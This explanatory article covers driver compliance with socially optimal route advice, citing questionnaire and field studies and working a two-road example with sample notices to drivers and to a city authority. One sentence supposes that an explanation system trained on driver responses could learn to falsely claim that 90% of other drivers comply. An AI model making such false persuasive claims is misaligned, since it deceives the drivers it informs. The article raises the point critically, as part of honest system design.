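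In the questionnaire, 98% of the Helsinki drivers and all of the Amsterdam drivers said they would accept some detour for a more liveable city. On the road, they took the slower route 47% of the time in Helsinki and 62% in Amsterdam, although the Amsterdam figure comes from only eight people and 29 route requests. Part of the gap arises because the questionnaire counted anyone who would accept two extra minutes as willing. But even when the detour added no more than 10% to the trip, drivers took it only 57% of the time for liveability and 60% for safety.

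Vosough and Roncoli also report that an earlier study found 57% compliance in a questionnaire and 31% in a field test in the Dutch city of Enschede. Drivers can change their minds on the way, even when they chose a route just before leaving. *Drivers' compliance with social route recommendations* (Vol, Vosough and Roncoli, 2023) compared the routes app users picked before leaving with the ones they drove. The size of the delay was among the factors that affected both which route they chose and how likely they were to abandon it.

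#### The size of the delay

*Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum*, a questionnaire study by Vosough and Roncoli, confirms that fewer people comply as the delay grows. 80% of respondents would accept a trip 10% longer than the quickest, and the share fell almost in a straight line for longer detours, with a marked drop beyond 30%. The same trip on the long road can look 17% or 100% longer, depending on the comparison. If drivers respond to the percentage they see, a designer who wants compliance has a strong reason to show only the smaller figure.

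Drivers also refuse detours for reasons other than delay. In the Enschede test, where detours added two to seven minutes, only 3 of the 13 drivers who gave a reason for refusing said the delay was too long.

#### The reason and the reward

In the Helsinki and Amsterdam questionnaire, drivers accepted longer detours for safety and lower emissions than for liveability, perhaps because those goals are more specific. On the road, Vosough and Roncoli found no clear difference between safety and liveability. *Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum* found that a message advising drivers to help relieve congestion worked better than information about emissions without advice. But the two messages differed in both goal and form, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

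The questionnaire also varied what drivers learned about other people and whether they received anything in return. The table shows the longest detour drivers would accept for a more liveable city.

| Message | Up to 2 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel times and the benefit to the city | 50% | 42% | 6% |
| The same, and 50% of other drivers comply | 36% | 53% | 8% |
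| The same, and 90% of other drivers comply | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Travel times, the benefit and €1 in cash | 15% | 50% | 33% |

Payment had the largest effect, but the app did not offer any, so there is no evidence here of how it would affect drivers on the road. Telling drivers that 90% of others complied also seemed to help, but when the figure was 50% or 70%, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The compliance rates on the road were 47% and 62%, so the 90% claim would have been false, and a true one might not have worked. An explanation system trained on drivers' responses, with no check on the facts, could easily learn to make the false claim.

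A notice should also mention costs that the objective leaves out. When TU Delft asked a panel of Dutch motorists about such schemes, some objected that the extra kilometres would harm the environment.

### What the explanation can promise

Full compliance may bring only a modest benefit. *Travelers' Compliance With Social Routing Advice* (2019) simulated a large real road network and found that total travel time would fall by 3.6% if everyone followed the advice. To achieve half of that saving, about 30% of travellers would have to be willing to take a detour. On a half-hour trip, 3.6% is about one minute, and Essen (2018) reports that most travellers would save less than two minutes. A driver who takes a detour may therefore notice the delay, even though hardly anyone notices the time saved.

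The compliance rates on the road were all above 30%, but they came from small groups of volunteers. The simulation paper predicts that a real service would persuade only a minority, and it finds that those who comply face longer detours when fewer people do.

Low compliance can even make an explanation false. Suppose that ten of the 120 drivers have urgent reasons never to take the long road. The other 110 take turns on it, with 50 asked each morning, so each driver is asked on 5 of every 11 mornings. If everyone complies, each of the 110 spends 5 × 70 + 6 × 35 = 560 minutes driving over 11 mornings, 100 fewer than at the selfish equilibrium. But if only 15 of the 50 comply each morning, the short road takes 52.5 minutes. The group still gets 51% of the possible saving, but a driver who always complies now spends 665 minutes driving, 5 more than at the equilibrium. At least 17 of the 50 must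 comply for such a driver to gain anything.

Planners can allow for some drivers refusing their advice. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) describes a simulation in which software learned how likely drivers were to follow advice and planned accordingly. Average travel time was within 2% of the time under perfect compliance. Ignoring refusals when planning made travel time only 0.2% worse, so the small loss may be due more to that network than to the method. In an experiment in ten large US cities, Google Research reports that coordinating even a small fraction of trips can measurably raise driving speeds across a city. If that holds elsewhere, a city could let drivers refuse and still get much of the benefit.

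### A notice to a driver

The following notice is for one of the 110 drivers who take turns. Its travel times come from the two-road example, and the procedure for objecting is invented.

> Today is your turn on the long road, and your trip will take about 70 minutes. The city asks 50 of 120 drivers to take this road each morning to keep the total driving time of all 120 as low as possible. Without the plan, everyone would take the short road and need about 60 minutes, so you lose 10 minutes today and the 70 drivers on the short road save 25 minutes each. You have 5 turns in every 11 mornings, and over those mornings you should save 100 minutes in total. Ten drivers are exempt. These figures are estimates and depend on other drivers taking their turns. If fewer than 17 of the 50 do so, you will lose time overall. You can see last month's number in the app. You may take the short road today,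 which would take you about 35 minutes and delay each driver there by half a minute. You can move your turn by pressing "Not today", without giving a reason. You can also contact the traffic office to ask for an exemption or make a complaint, and a member of staff will answer within five working days.

The sentence about the 35-minute trip will tempt some drivers to switch. But if the notice left it out, they could learn about the trip from a neighbour and would then have good reason to doubt the rest.

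### A statement for the city authority

The authority needs a fuller explanation than the driver does, because it decides whether the plan should exist. That explanation must cover the alternatives, the effect of the exemptions, and what happens if many drivers refuse to follow the plan.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Objective | The least total travel time for 120 morning drivers. It does not count fuel, noise or the interests of people who live beside either road. |
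| Comparison | Everyone on the short road, at 60 minutes each and 7,200 in total. This is a calculation, because nobody has observed that traffic since the plan began. |
| Gain | A total of 5,950 minutes, which is 1,250 minutes or 17% less. |
| Loss | Each morning, 50 drivers lose 10 minutes compared with having no plan. Their trips are 35 minutes longer than those on the short road. |
| Who bears it | The 110 drivers who take turns average 50.9 minutes, and the ten exempt drivers average 35. The exemptions add 1.3 minutes to the average trip of each of the 110. |
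| Alternative | Sending 39 drivers instead of 50 would spare 11 people a turn each morning and raise the total to 6,010.5 minutes. |
| Uncertainty | If 23 of the 50 comply, the group saves 885.5 minutes a morning, and a driver who takes every turn saves 19 minutes over 11 mornings. If 15 comply, the group saves 637.5 minutes, but that driver loses 5. |
| Objections | Drivers may decline any turn. The traffic office publishes refusals, complaints and exemptions every month, and an independent reviewer hears appeals. The city suspends the plan if fewer than 17 drivers a day comply for two weeks. |

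The authority should also publish the rules for exemptions, because exemptions lengthen everyone else's average trip. A driver who asks why some neighbours never take a turn should be able to read those rules, but doesn't need to know which neighbour is having hospital treatment.
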